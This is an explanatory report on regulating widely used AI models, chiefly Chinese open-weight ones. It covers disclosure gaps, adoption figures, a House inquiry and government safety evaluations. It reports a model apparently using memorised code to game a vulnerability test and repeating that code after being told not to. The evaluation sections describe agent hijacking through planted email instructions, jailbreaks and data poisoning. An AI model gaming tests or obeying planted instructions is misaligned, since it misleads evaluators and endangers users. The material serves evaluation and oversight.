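# Regulating widely used AI models whose training data and safety practices are hard to inspect

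## What makes an AI model hard to inspect?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text, and increasingly carries out tasks on a computer, by calculating with billions of numbers called weights. Training software, rather than a programmer, sets these weights by repeatedly adjusting them while the model tries to predict a huge body of text. The final weights determine how the model behaves. Many companies build chatbots, coding assistants and office tools on such models without knowing what text the model learned from, which dangers its developer tested for, or which earlier models its developer used to build it.

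Much of the current dispute is about Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and Z.ai's GLM. American and European developers also withhold a good deal of information, in some respects more than Chinese developers do. A developer's country, its disclosures and its model's behaviour in tests are each a poor guide to the other two.

### From raw text to a released model

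Few developers publish enough for an outsider to follow a model's development from start to finish. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, does. Its paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) sets out each stage of one model family's development, along with the files that stage produced.

Developers first collect data by crawling the web, downloading public datasets, licensing archives, paying people to write examples, reusing their customers' conversations and having other models generate text. They then use software to remove duplicates and junk. For Olmo 3, this left a pool of 9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), from which the team drew a training mix of about 6 trillion. A full record of this stage consists of the pool, the mix and the code that turned one into the other.

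In pretraining, the longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token across the whole mix of training data. Two shorter rounds follow, one weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and the other towards long documents. These rounds leave behind training code, settings, logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training.

A freshly pretrained model can continue text but makes a poor assistant, so the developer trains it further, first on sample answers to imitate, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally on problems where it is rewarded for answers that pass a check. This stage also includes training to refuse harmful requests. The record of this stage is the samples, pairs and problems, and the names of any other models that wrote or graded them. Training the 32-billion-weight reasoning version of Olmo 3 took about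 56 days in all on a cluster of 1,024 specialised chips, which would cost roughly $2.75 million to rent, and the most widely used models are far larger.

Safety testing should come next. Testers try to get the model to give dangerous help or act against its user. A good record of this testing lists the risks considered, the prompts, the scoring code, the results and any outside testers. A developer can skip testing and still have a working product, and inspecting the weights won't reveal that it was skipped.

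A developer releases a model either by posting its weights for download or by keeping them private and selling access through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to the model. Documentation may include a model card (a short description of the model's makeup, uses and limits) and a change log. API access was the most common way to release notable models in 2025, and developers rarely shared training code, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), which summarises Stanford's yearly AI Index.

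A model's openness depends on what its developer publishes. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) sorts current models on this basis. A closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude, is available only as a service. An open-weight model, such as DeepSeek V4, Qwen 3 or Meta's Llama 4, can be downloaded, but without its training data or its training pipeline (the code, settings and steps that turned the data into weights). A fully open model, such as Olmo or the Swiss model Apertus, can be downloaded with both. The boundary is a little blurry, since the paper counts Nvidia's Nemotron 3 as fully open even though Nvidia lacks the rights to redistribute some of its training data. The label "open source" is used even more loosely. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examines sixteen notable open releases and finds that none includes the data recipe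 that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

### Withheld facts and unreadable weights

AI models are hard to inspect for two reasons, which call for different remedies. One is that developers withhold information. DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) is more than fifty pages long and gives the number of layers, the learning rate and the techniques used to stabilize training. It describes the training data only in a short passage, as more than 32 trillion tokens of "mathematical contents, codes, web pages, long documents, and other high-quality categories". The passage names no outside dataset, and the table of contents lists no section on safety testing.

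Developers have reasons to withhold information about their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scores 13 companies' disclosures, points to the risk of copyright lawsuits as a reason to withhold details about data, and to competition as a reason to withhold details about computing power. Published risk results could also help someone sue. But these pressures affect the whole industry, and IBM still answered every one of the index's questions about the inputs to its model, while Midjourney and Mistral answered none. Much of the nondisclosure is therefore a choice, which a customer or a law could change.

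The other cause is that nobody can tell how a model will behave by reading its weights, so full disclosure would not remove it. In ordinary software, a reviewer can find the line of code that deletes a file and see what triggers it. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model has 1.6 trillion weights, and none of them can be read this way. Zingg and colleagues write that weights have no clear semantic link to behaviour. Specialists can build detectors for particular flaws, but they cannot go through a model and list everything it will do.

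Publishing the training data does not solve this either, because there is too much of it to inspect in any depth. One person reading 300 tokens a minute without sleep would need about 200,000 years to read the DeepSeek-V4 corpus. Software can search it faster, but only for things someone has thought to look for, and a few poisoned documents can be enough to plant hidden behaviour. Outsiders also have no practical way to confirm that a large model's published weights came from the published data, a problem discussed in a later section.

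### Four things an outsider may not know

Buyers and regulators often ask whether a model is "transparent". That question can be split into four: what the model was trained on, how the developer tested it for safety, which earlier models it was derived from, and which model a given service is actually running. A developer can disclose one of these fully and say nothing about the rest.

| Unknown | Closed model | Open-weight model | Fully open model |
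|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Seldom more than broad categories | Often the total size and broad categories | All or most of the data |
| Safety testing | The developer's report, if any; outsiders can test through the service | The developer's report, if any; outsiders can test the weights directly | As for open-weight models, usually with the evaluation code |
| Origin | The developer's word | The developer's word, plus clues in the weights | Documented, though closed models may have written some of the data |
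| Model behind a service | The provider's word, plus tests of behaviour | The host's word, or the user's own check when self-hosting | As for open-weight models |

Training data matter for copyright, privacy, bias and the reliability of benchmark scores. If the test questions were in the training text, a high score may reflect memorization. None of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues scored adequately discloses this overlap, and eight say nothing usable about the size, languages or subject mix of their data. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that even a list of contents leaves out the practices and rationales that shaped the dataset.

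Companies are more likely to publish tests that help sell a model than tests that might count against it. Twelve of the 13 companies publish tests of what their models can do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Of these, only IBM gave enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds that the most advanced models rarely come with results on benchmarks of responsible behaviour. Without published results, customers cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one, because a company may have tested its model without reporting it.

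The models that generated, filtered or graded an AI model's training data are often not public knowledge, even though the developer's country usually is. In *Model Maps*, Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) traced the ancestry of 15 model families by hand and recorded 2,778 dependencies, some nine steps back from the finished model. Faults can pass from one model to another through these dependencies. Hong and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that an early version of Claude 4 was accidentally trained on false statements generated by Claude 3 and then repeated them. Full openness makes a model's ancestry easier to trace, but the ancestry can still be complex. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) counts 409 upstream models, datasets and other components behind a single version of Olmo 3.

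Uncertainty about which model a service is running is the easiest of the four to overlook, because the service displays a name. A provider can update the model under that name, send some requests to another model, or run a compressed copy with less precise weights (quantization), which may behave slightly differently. Mozilla notes that its benchmark score for Anthropic's Fable 5 is for a deployed system with fallbacks, so the score reflects a combination of models more than a single set of weights. Six of the 13 companies in the index, including Amazon, Meta and DeepSeek, disclose no protocol for numbering and retiring versions.

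### Three ways to use a model, and who sees the data

A user's text has to reach the machine that runs the model. Whoever controls that machine can in principle read and keep the text, however open the model is.

When people use a developer's own app or service, the developer receives everything they type or upload. It may store this material and, depending on its terms, train later models on it. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) points out that a law firm that summarises contracts this way needs to know how the developer stores them.

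A third-party host, usually a cloud company, runs the model on its own servers and receives the customer's data. For an open-weight model, the host needs only a copy of the weights, so the developer need not see any of the traffic. For a closed model under licence, what the developer sees depends on its contract with the host, and the customer has to ask to find out. The host also decides which version to run and which filters to add.

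Self-hosting means running downloaded weights on hardware the user controls, without having to send anything to the developer or a host. To guard against look-alike copies that someone has tampered with, the user can compare the download's hash, a short code computed from the file, with the one the developer published. Self-hosting does not guarantee privacy, however. Zingg and colleagues cite research that found malicious code packaged with some models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. An AI agent with network access could also send data out if someone had trained it to. The user also becomes responsible for safeguards, because the download does not include any filters or monitoring that run on the developer's service.

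Concern about "using DeepSeek" can therefore refer to different risks. People who use DeepSeek's app send their text to the company, but a hospital that runs the same weights on an isolated server does not. The hospital is still affected by whatever the model learned in training.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Wan and colleagues compile an index, first published in 2023, that comes closest to a common measure of what AI companies withhold. The 2025 edition scores each company's flagship foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which others build products, on 100 indicators: 34 on inputs such as data and computing power, 30 on the model and its testing, and 36 on its use after release. Each sufficient disclosure earns a point. Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed on 89.4% of them. The companies could then object or disclose more, which raised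 scores by almost ten points on average. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers assembled the other six, including those for DeepSeek, Alibaba and Anthropic, from public documents. The scores therefore partly reflect how much effort each company put into the exercise.

IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last at 14. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives DeepSeek 32 and Alibaba 26, in the first year that the index covered Chinese companies. Meta, which also released open weights, got 31. The subject scores are more informative than the totals:

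| Company | How it acquired its data | Basic facts about the model | Risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek | 17% | 75% | 20% |
| Alibaba | 17% | 75% | 0% |
| Meta | 33% | 75% | 20% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 25% | 60% |
| Google | 33% | 0% | 20% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% | 60% |

DeepSeek and Alibaba disclose far more than OpenAI about how their models are built, but far less about risk. All three disclose little about how they acquire data.

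The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. Most news reports cite this drop, but it overstates the decline. The researchers rewrote the test between editions, so 55 of the 100 indicators are new, only nine are unchanged, and several are stricter. The 2025 edition also added DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, which average 21.5, while the other nine companies average about 49. Still, some of the decline is real, since Meta issued no technical report for Llama 4 and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the computing power and energy used for its model.

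Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that the whole industry discloses least about training data, the computing power used in training, how people use the models, and the resulting impact on society.

None of this measures safety, because a company earns the point for publishing its risk results whether they are reassuring or alarming. On some questions, it can also earn a point by stating that it lacks the information and naming who has it. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, tries to judge safety practices in its AI Safety Index. No company scored higher than a C+ in the edition that WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) covered in July.

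No 2026 edition of the transparency index appears to have come out by early December 2026, and Exame was still reporting the 2025 results as current in October. Those results cover flagship models as of May 2025, so DeepSeek's score of 32 is for DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's 26 is for Qwen 3, and DeepSeek-V4 has no score.

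## How widely are these models used, and why?

Nobody knows how many people or companies use open-weight models, because anyone can copy the weights without opening an account. Researchers instead count downloads, derivative models (those made by further training or altering another model's weights) and traffic through services that run models for customers. Chinese open-weight models are now well ahead of American ones on each measure. Their share of all AI use is far less certain.

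### Downloads and derivative models

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) provides the most detailed count of downloads, covering about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face. By March 2026, Chinese models had reached 1.15 billion cumulative downloads, up from 97 million a year earlier. American models had reached 723 million and European models 163 million. Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for 942 million downloads, about twice as many as Meta's Llama.

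A download here means any request to Hugging Face for a model's files, so the number of downloads is not the number of users. A company's automated tests may download the same small model every day, and each download counts, while a bank that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers adds only one to the total. Cloud companies often keep their own copies, and some users download from other sites, such as ModelScope in China.

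Small models, which are cheap to run and convenient for testing, dominate download totals. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about three-quarters of downloads, and in February 2026 six small Qwen 3 models drew as many downloads as six entire organisations, including OpenAI and Nvidia. Lambert and Brand also compare each model's downloads with those of similar-sized models at the same point after release. By this measure, among large models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super reach roughly 17 to 20 times the benchmark for their class, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7 fall below it. The Chinese lead in downloads therefore comes mostly from Qwen, which owes much of its lead to small models.

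The Chinese share also depends on what the total includes. Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of all Hugging Face downloads in the year to August 2025, and American developers for 15.8%, according to figures that The Decoder took from Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025). A congressional report of November 2026 puts the Chinese share at 41% over the preceding year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Lambert and Brand's totals give a Chinese share of 56%, but they exclude image generators and other models that do not write text, and they cover only prominent developers.

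Derivative models are better evidence that someone is building on a model, since a person has to train or alter a copy and upload it. In February 2026, 70% of new derivatives on Hugging Face were based on Chinese models, up from 10% in November 2023. Lambert and Brand identify the base model from a tag on the derivative's page, so they miss derivatives without the tag and those that companies keep in-house. They also count any derivative with more than five downloads, which includes many that hardly anyone uses.

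### Traffic on OpenRouter

OpenRouter is an American service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of competing models and publishes how many tokens each one processes. In August 2026, 60% of token requests from the United States went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, according to *America Needs Homegrown Open-Weight Models* (Uren, 2026), an article on the legal and security site Lawfare. OpenRouter's *In-Region Routing* reports that the open-weight share of both American and European requests has risen steadily.

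eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Chinese models processed about 60% of the tokens used by American companies on OpenRouter. This July figure is not interchangeable with the August one, which covers open-weight models from any country.

Chinese models' share of worldwide use depends on whether the total includes tokens credited to neither China nor the United States. In *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, an article for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Chu (2026) reports that Chinese models processed 87 trillion tokens and American models 19 trillion in the week of 5–11 October. The Chinese figure is 82% of the tokens credited to either country, but only about half of the 172 trillion processed worldwide that week, because the published breakdown credits some 66 trillion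 to neither.

Tokens measure the volume of text, which is a poor guide to the number of customers or the money they spend. An AI agent working through a company's code overnight can use more tokens than thousands of people asking short questions. Rogin and Frankel write in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* that Chinese models have become a common choice for this kind of bulk work. These models' share of tokens therefore probably exceeds their share of customers.

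OpenRouter's customers are also unusual in that they are largely developers who want to switch easily between models. The Japanese technology editor Isshiki (一色) cautions in *あなたが使うAIの「中身」、実は中国モデルかも* that they do not represent American AI use as a whole. The data leave out everyone who buys directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so closed models look less popular than they are. They also leave out self-hosting, which appears in no model provider's billing records, so open-weight use is understated too. Nobody has a good estimate of either gap.

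Academic papers offer evidence beyond market data, since researchers usually name the models they use. Among papers that rely on a single model family, *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) finds that 22% use Qwen and that Chinese models make up 60.5% of open-weight use. However, researchers often need access to the weights, so their choices may not resemble those of businesses.

The investor Martin Casado estimated an 80% chance that a startup pitching with open-weight models was using Chinese ones, according to the newsletter Memorandum. His remark is often misquoted as saying that 80% of American startups use Chinese models.

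### The House investigation

Company records can fill some of the gaps in public data. In April 2026, two US House committees wrote to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. They asked which Chinese models the companies used, why they chose them and what contact they had with the developers (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). The delivery company DoorDash received a similar letter in July.

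John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, who chair the House Select Committee on China and the House Committee on Homeland Security, announced their findings on 20 November in the Select Committee's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). Both are Republicans, and the report is theirs rather than a bipartisan finding. The Homeland Security Committee's foreword describes seven months of document requests and company briefings, along with classified briefings, closed-door roundtables and consultations with leading AI developers, some of which compete with the Chinese models under investigation.

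Airbnb told the committees that it runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day (IANS, *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI*, 2026). These figures do not show how much of Airbnb's AI work depends on Qwen. The company told CNBC that its AI activity "primarily runs on U.S.-native models" (quoted in Cheng, *China's cheap AI flood*, 2026).

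DoorDash said its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and that it had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families in a "non-trivial" way. According to Bot Mutiny, the company's threshold for "non-trivial" was $5,000 in computing and serving costs, which is low enough to include minor uses. Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi, but this became public only after an outside developer noticed.

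Airbnb and DoorDash both said they had paid no Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one. This supports the chairmen's finding that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used but that much of this use is hard to track. A regulator looking for contracts with Alibaba or payments to it would have found neither at Airbnb. But the three cases do not show how common such use is. The chairmen call them illustrative, and Airbnb's chief executive had praised Qwen publicly before the inquiry began.

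The evidence on security is weaker than the evidence on use. Uren, who agrees with the report overall, calls it "a bit handwavy" on the specific risks to companies. The chairmen warn that ordinary evaluations may miss problems in Chinese models, but he replies that this is probably true of any AI system. The precautions the companies described also reassured him. The report cites outside research, including findings that some Chinese models write less secure code when prompts mention politically sensitive subjects. Those findings concern how particular models behave in tests and do not establish that Airbnb or DoorDash has suffered any harm.

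### Why companies choose them

All three companies told the committees that they choose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. Cost gets the most attention. According to the House report, American models cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones when customers buy access through an API.

The gap is usually smaller than that. Justin Summerville of OpenRouter puts Chinese open models at 60–90% below the main American ones, which means that the American models cost between 2.5 and 10 times as much. Isshiki compares list prices from August 2026 for a million tokens of input and a million of output:

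| Model | Developer | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic (US) | $60.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI (US) | $35.00 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | $18.00 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai (China) | $5.80 |

A model with a low price per token is not always cheap to use, because it may need more tokens or attempts than another model to finish the same job. Self-hosting removes the fee per token, but the user has to pay for chips and for staff to run them. The House report does not evaluate that cost.

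Prices are low partly because anyone with servers can offer a model whose weights are public. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* explains that competition among these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. The House chairmen also point to state investment funds and subsidised computing, which help Chinese developers bear heavy losses. If that support ended, hosts could keep selling existing models at much the same price, but the developers might publish fewer new ones. Some recent licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

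A cheap model also has to be good enough. Most corporate AI work does not need the smartest model, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). The gap between the best open-weight and closed models had also narrowed by the summer. Kimi K3, released in July, scored 57 on a widely used index of AI benchmarks, three points behind the best closed American model at the time. American open-weight models were less competitive. The best of them came tenth among open-weight models in the ranking that the committees consulted, behind six Chinese models.

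The freedom to adapt a model matters most to companies that build products on it. A company that has the weights can train the model further on its own data or change its behavior, and can keep the resulting version as long as it likes. Airbnb told the committees that closed models offered "limited flexibility" by comparison. Control can also improve speed, because a company can pick a small model and run it on servers close to its customers. Airbnb's chief executive called Qwen "fast and cheap".

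Many companies also want to avoid dependence on a single supplier, which could raise its prices, withdraw a model or change how it behaves. By August 2025, Oversea-Chinese Banking, a large bank in Singapore, had built around 30 internal tools using several open models, including Google's Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek, so that it could switch when a better one appeared (Hindustan Times, *China’s Lead in Open-Source AI Jolts Washington and Silicon Valley*). Microsoft (2026) makes the same case for open weights in an industry letter. Such statements deserve some caution because the companies speaking against a ban all have a business interest in preventing one (Fortune, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, 2026). Even so, the House chairmen accepted in their July letter to DoorDash that independence from a few closed providers was a practical reason to use Chinese models.

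These reasons have little to do with disclosure. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied 134 posts and 2,270 comments from a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines. Some members insisted that a model is open only if its developer publishes the training data and code, but others valued any release they could use. Members used open models for reasons that included privacy, reliability and freedom from a provider's restrictions. The posts end in January 2025 and come largely from enthusiasts, but the companies in the House investigation gave broadly similar reasons. A developer can evidently attract many users while disclosing little about its training data, so customers alone may not put much pressure on it to disclose more.

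### What wide adoption means for regulators

Restricting a model becomes more expensive once companies have built products on it. The House chairmen compare Chinese AI to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was affordable, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could move most other uses almost immediately. The cost of removal therefore depends on how deeply a company has built a model into its systems, which download and token counts do not measure.

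Finding the models may be harder than replacing them. A company can download a model once, alter it, rename it and sell it inside another product, whereas a radio mast stays where the carrier put it. The developer of a closed model has a list of its direct customers and can cut them off or notify them of a fault, but nobody has such a list for Qwen. A government can still block the developer's app or forbid its agencies to use a model, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. OODA Loop's *China's AI for All Offensive Defies US Containment Playbook* makes a similar point by contrasting downloadable software with electric cars, which a government can tax at the border.

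Political pressure can change companies' choices without a ban. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Such pressure works best on companies already known to use the models.

Wide adoption also means that one flaw can reach many products. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, which the Japanese government helped fund, turned out to be built on DeepSeek V3, and that Singapore's flagship Sea-Lion model is built on Qwen. If Qwen had a serious flaw, Alibaba could publish a corrected version, but each company running an old copy or a derivative would have to learn of the problem and fix it itself. A flaw in a closed model can spread just as widely, but the developer can usually correct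 it for every customer at once.

Concentration has one advantage for regulators. Because so many products are built on a few model families, carefully testing a handful of base models would provide a first check on much of the market. Further training can remove a flaw or introduce a new one, so the most important derivatives would still need their own tests.

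## What can outsiders learn by testing a model's behaviour?

Anyone who has a model's weights can test it without the developer's help by giving it tasks, recording what it does and scoring the results. Two government bodies do this regularly: the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). CAISI has recently become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, but the reports discussed here use the older name.

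Outside tests matter most when a developer publishes no safety results of its own. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The firm found published safety results for only 31 of the models, nine of which had results published at or before launch. The companies may have run tests privately, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable count for American developers.

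### How CAISI tested GLM-5.2

The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, the agency tested the model by downloading the weights from Hugging Face and running them on its own cloud servers, without using Z.ai's service. It chose a compressed version of the weights because Z.ai seems to serve that version to customers, and it used Z.ai's recommended settings.

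A mistake in the set-up can make a good model look bad. CAISI therefore ran two public benchmarks, one of graduate-level science questions and one of competition mathematics, and reproduced Z.ai's published scores. This confirmed that its copy of the model worked properly and that those two scores were repeatable.

CAISI then measured capability on nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software, science and mathematics. It combined the results with item response theory, a method psychologists developed for scoring exams. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and sets the probability of success at σ(θ − δ). The S-shaped function σ equals one half when ability matches difficulty and approaches 1 as ability rises further above it. CAISI fitted these values to the results of 35 models, so it could compare GLM-5.2 with older ones. GLM-5.2 was about level with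 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (December 2025) overall and with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in cybersecurity.

The next tests concerned agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as a user's email, and the agent obeys them. CAISI put GLM-5.2 in a simulated office with invented emails, calendars and documents, and tried 31 publicly known attacks, none of which succeeded. CAISI then used software that searches for attacks tailored to a particular model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more attempts than the other open-weight models tested, but fewer than the closed American ones. That search covered only one attacker goal and one route of attack.

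The results on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals). But it refused none of ten longer tasks that required it to develop a working software attack but did not sound malicious. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. The biology test measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether its answers were correct.

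Z.ai had published coding scores for GLM-5.2 but no results on cyber capability, agent security or safeguards. The hijacking result would have been good publicity for Z.ai, so a developer not publishing results on a subject is only weak evidence that its model does badly on it.

### Checking a public test against a private one

Public benchmarks carry a particular risk of contamination, which means that test questions or their answers are in a model's training data. In SWE-Bench Verified, for example, a model must fix reported bugs in 12 popular software projects whose code is online. In PortBench, which CAISI built and has not released, a model must rewrite a program in another programming language. CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers, so their developers never saw PortBench's questions.

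| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3 | 41.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6 | 43.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1 | 60.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0 | 78.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 89.6 | 80.1 |

Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. GLM-5.2 trails Opus 4.8 by about 12 points on the public test and 19 on the private one.

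This gap does not prove that GLM-5.2 had seen the answers to SWE-Bench. The two tests measure different skills, and a developer can train a model heavily on fixing bugs without using the test questions. Opus 4.8 also scores 26 points lower on the private PortBench than on the public SWE-Bench, while GPT-5.5 scores only three points lower, so anyone who suspects GLM-5.2's developer because of the gap should suspect Anthropic too. Differences in points can also mislead, because scores bunch together near the top of a scale. CAISI's own method compares models by odds. On that measure, Opus 4.8's lead over GLM-5.2 is roughly 2.2 to 1 on both tests, while GPT-5.5's lead grows from 1.4 to 1 on SWE-Bench to about 5 to 1 on PortBench. The PortBench results do show that GLM-5.2's public score is a poor guide to how it will handle unfamiliar work.

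Stronger evidence of contamination comes from watching a model use remembered material. The security firm Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, to find them. A model that remembers the original code can notice what has changed. Recalled code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*), though in some of those runs it only supported a finding the model had already made. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly output remembered code after Irregular explicitly told it not to. Irregular has seen closed models rely on remembered code too. Cutting off a model's internet access does not prevent this, because what it remembers is in its weights.

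Evaluators want questions that no model has seen, but outsiders cannot check a secret test for mistakes. CAISI has published only a short description of PortBench, so readers have to trust its account of what the test measures.

### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek and Kimi

CAISI began its published series on Chinese models in September 2025 by comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. With a common jailbreak, that DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. GLM-5.2 did much better ten months later, so such figures should not be applied to Chinese models as a group.

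In December 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking that included a test for censorship. CAISI asked the model politically sensitive questions and measured the share of Chinese Communist Party talking points that each answer agreed with. The average was about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, and the model showed minimal censorship in Spanish and Arabic. A company that tested it only in English would have missed most of the effect. These scores can't be compared with those in CAISI's earlier DeepSeek report, because CAISI had since expanded its set of questions.

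These results may not apply to models built using Chinese models. The American company CTGT trained a new model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that, when asked about the detention of Uyghurs, a DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence of camps, while CTGT's model said there was. CTGT sells customised models but says that none of them use Chinese models. Its experiment shows that a model trained this way need not inherit the censorship, but a buyer would still have to test each model.

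On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, DeepSeek V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind, level with GPT-5. Much of the difference came from tests that DeepSeek had not reported. On one of these, a mostly private set of abstract puzzles, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 46% and GPT-5.5 solved 79%. CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked them to produce this result.

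The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, before Moonshot had released the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only cybersecurity, and only a few tests, because of the way the model was hosted. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so this success applies only to small, weakly defended systems. Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack.

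### Other evaluations of the same models

Evaluators often express a model's ability as a lag, the time since a leading closed model reached the same level. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro trail by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* describes a separate estimate for GLM-5.3 by the research group Epoch AI. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports CAISI's figure for GLM-5.3, from an assessment published in September.

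| Model | Evaluator | Subject | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five subjects combined | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Short cyber tasks | About 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | All subjects combined | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI | Cyber | About 4 months |
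| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The evaluators agree that the best Chinese open-weight models are months rather than years behind the leading closed models in cybersecurity. Each estimate of the gap depends on which tasks the evaluator uses and which older model it considers equivalent, so a difference of two or three months between estimates means little.

Small details of the set-up can matter more than the choice of evaluator. Japan's AI Safety Institute asked GLM-5.3 to write working attacks for 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. The model scored 0.61 out of 16 on average, well below its predecessor, GLM-5.2. The testers found in the logs that in 32 of the 41 tasks GLM-5.3 had never called the tool that scores an attack. They changed three settings for how the test software handled the model's reasoning, and the score rose to 8.34, as 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超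 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports. GLM-5.2 scored 3.37 with the new settings. If the testers had published the first result, it would have suggested that the more dangerous model was harmless.

The corrected score is close to Z.ai's own figure of about 8.7 and CAISI's of about 9.8, which used the best of three attempts where the Japanese institute allowed one. The model attacked the browser component in isolation, without a real browser's surrounding protections. The flaws were already public, so the institute could not tell how much of the model's success came from memory.

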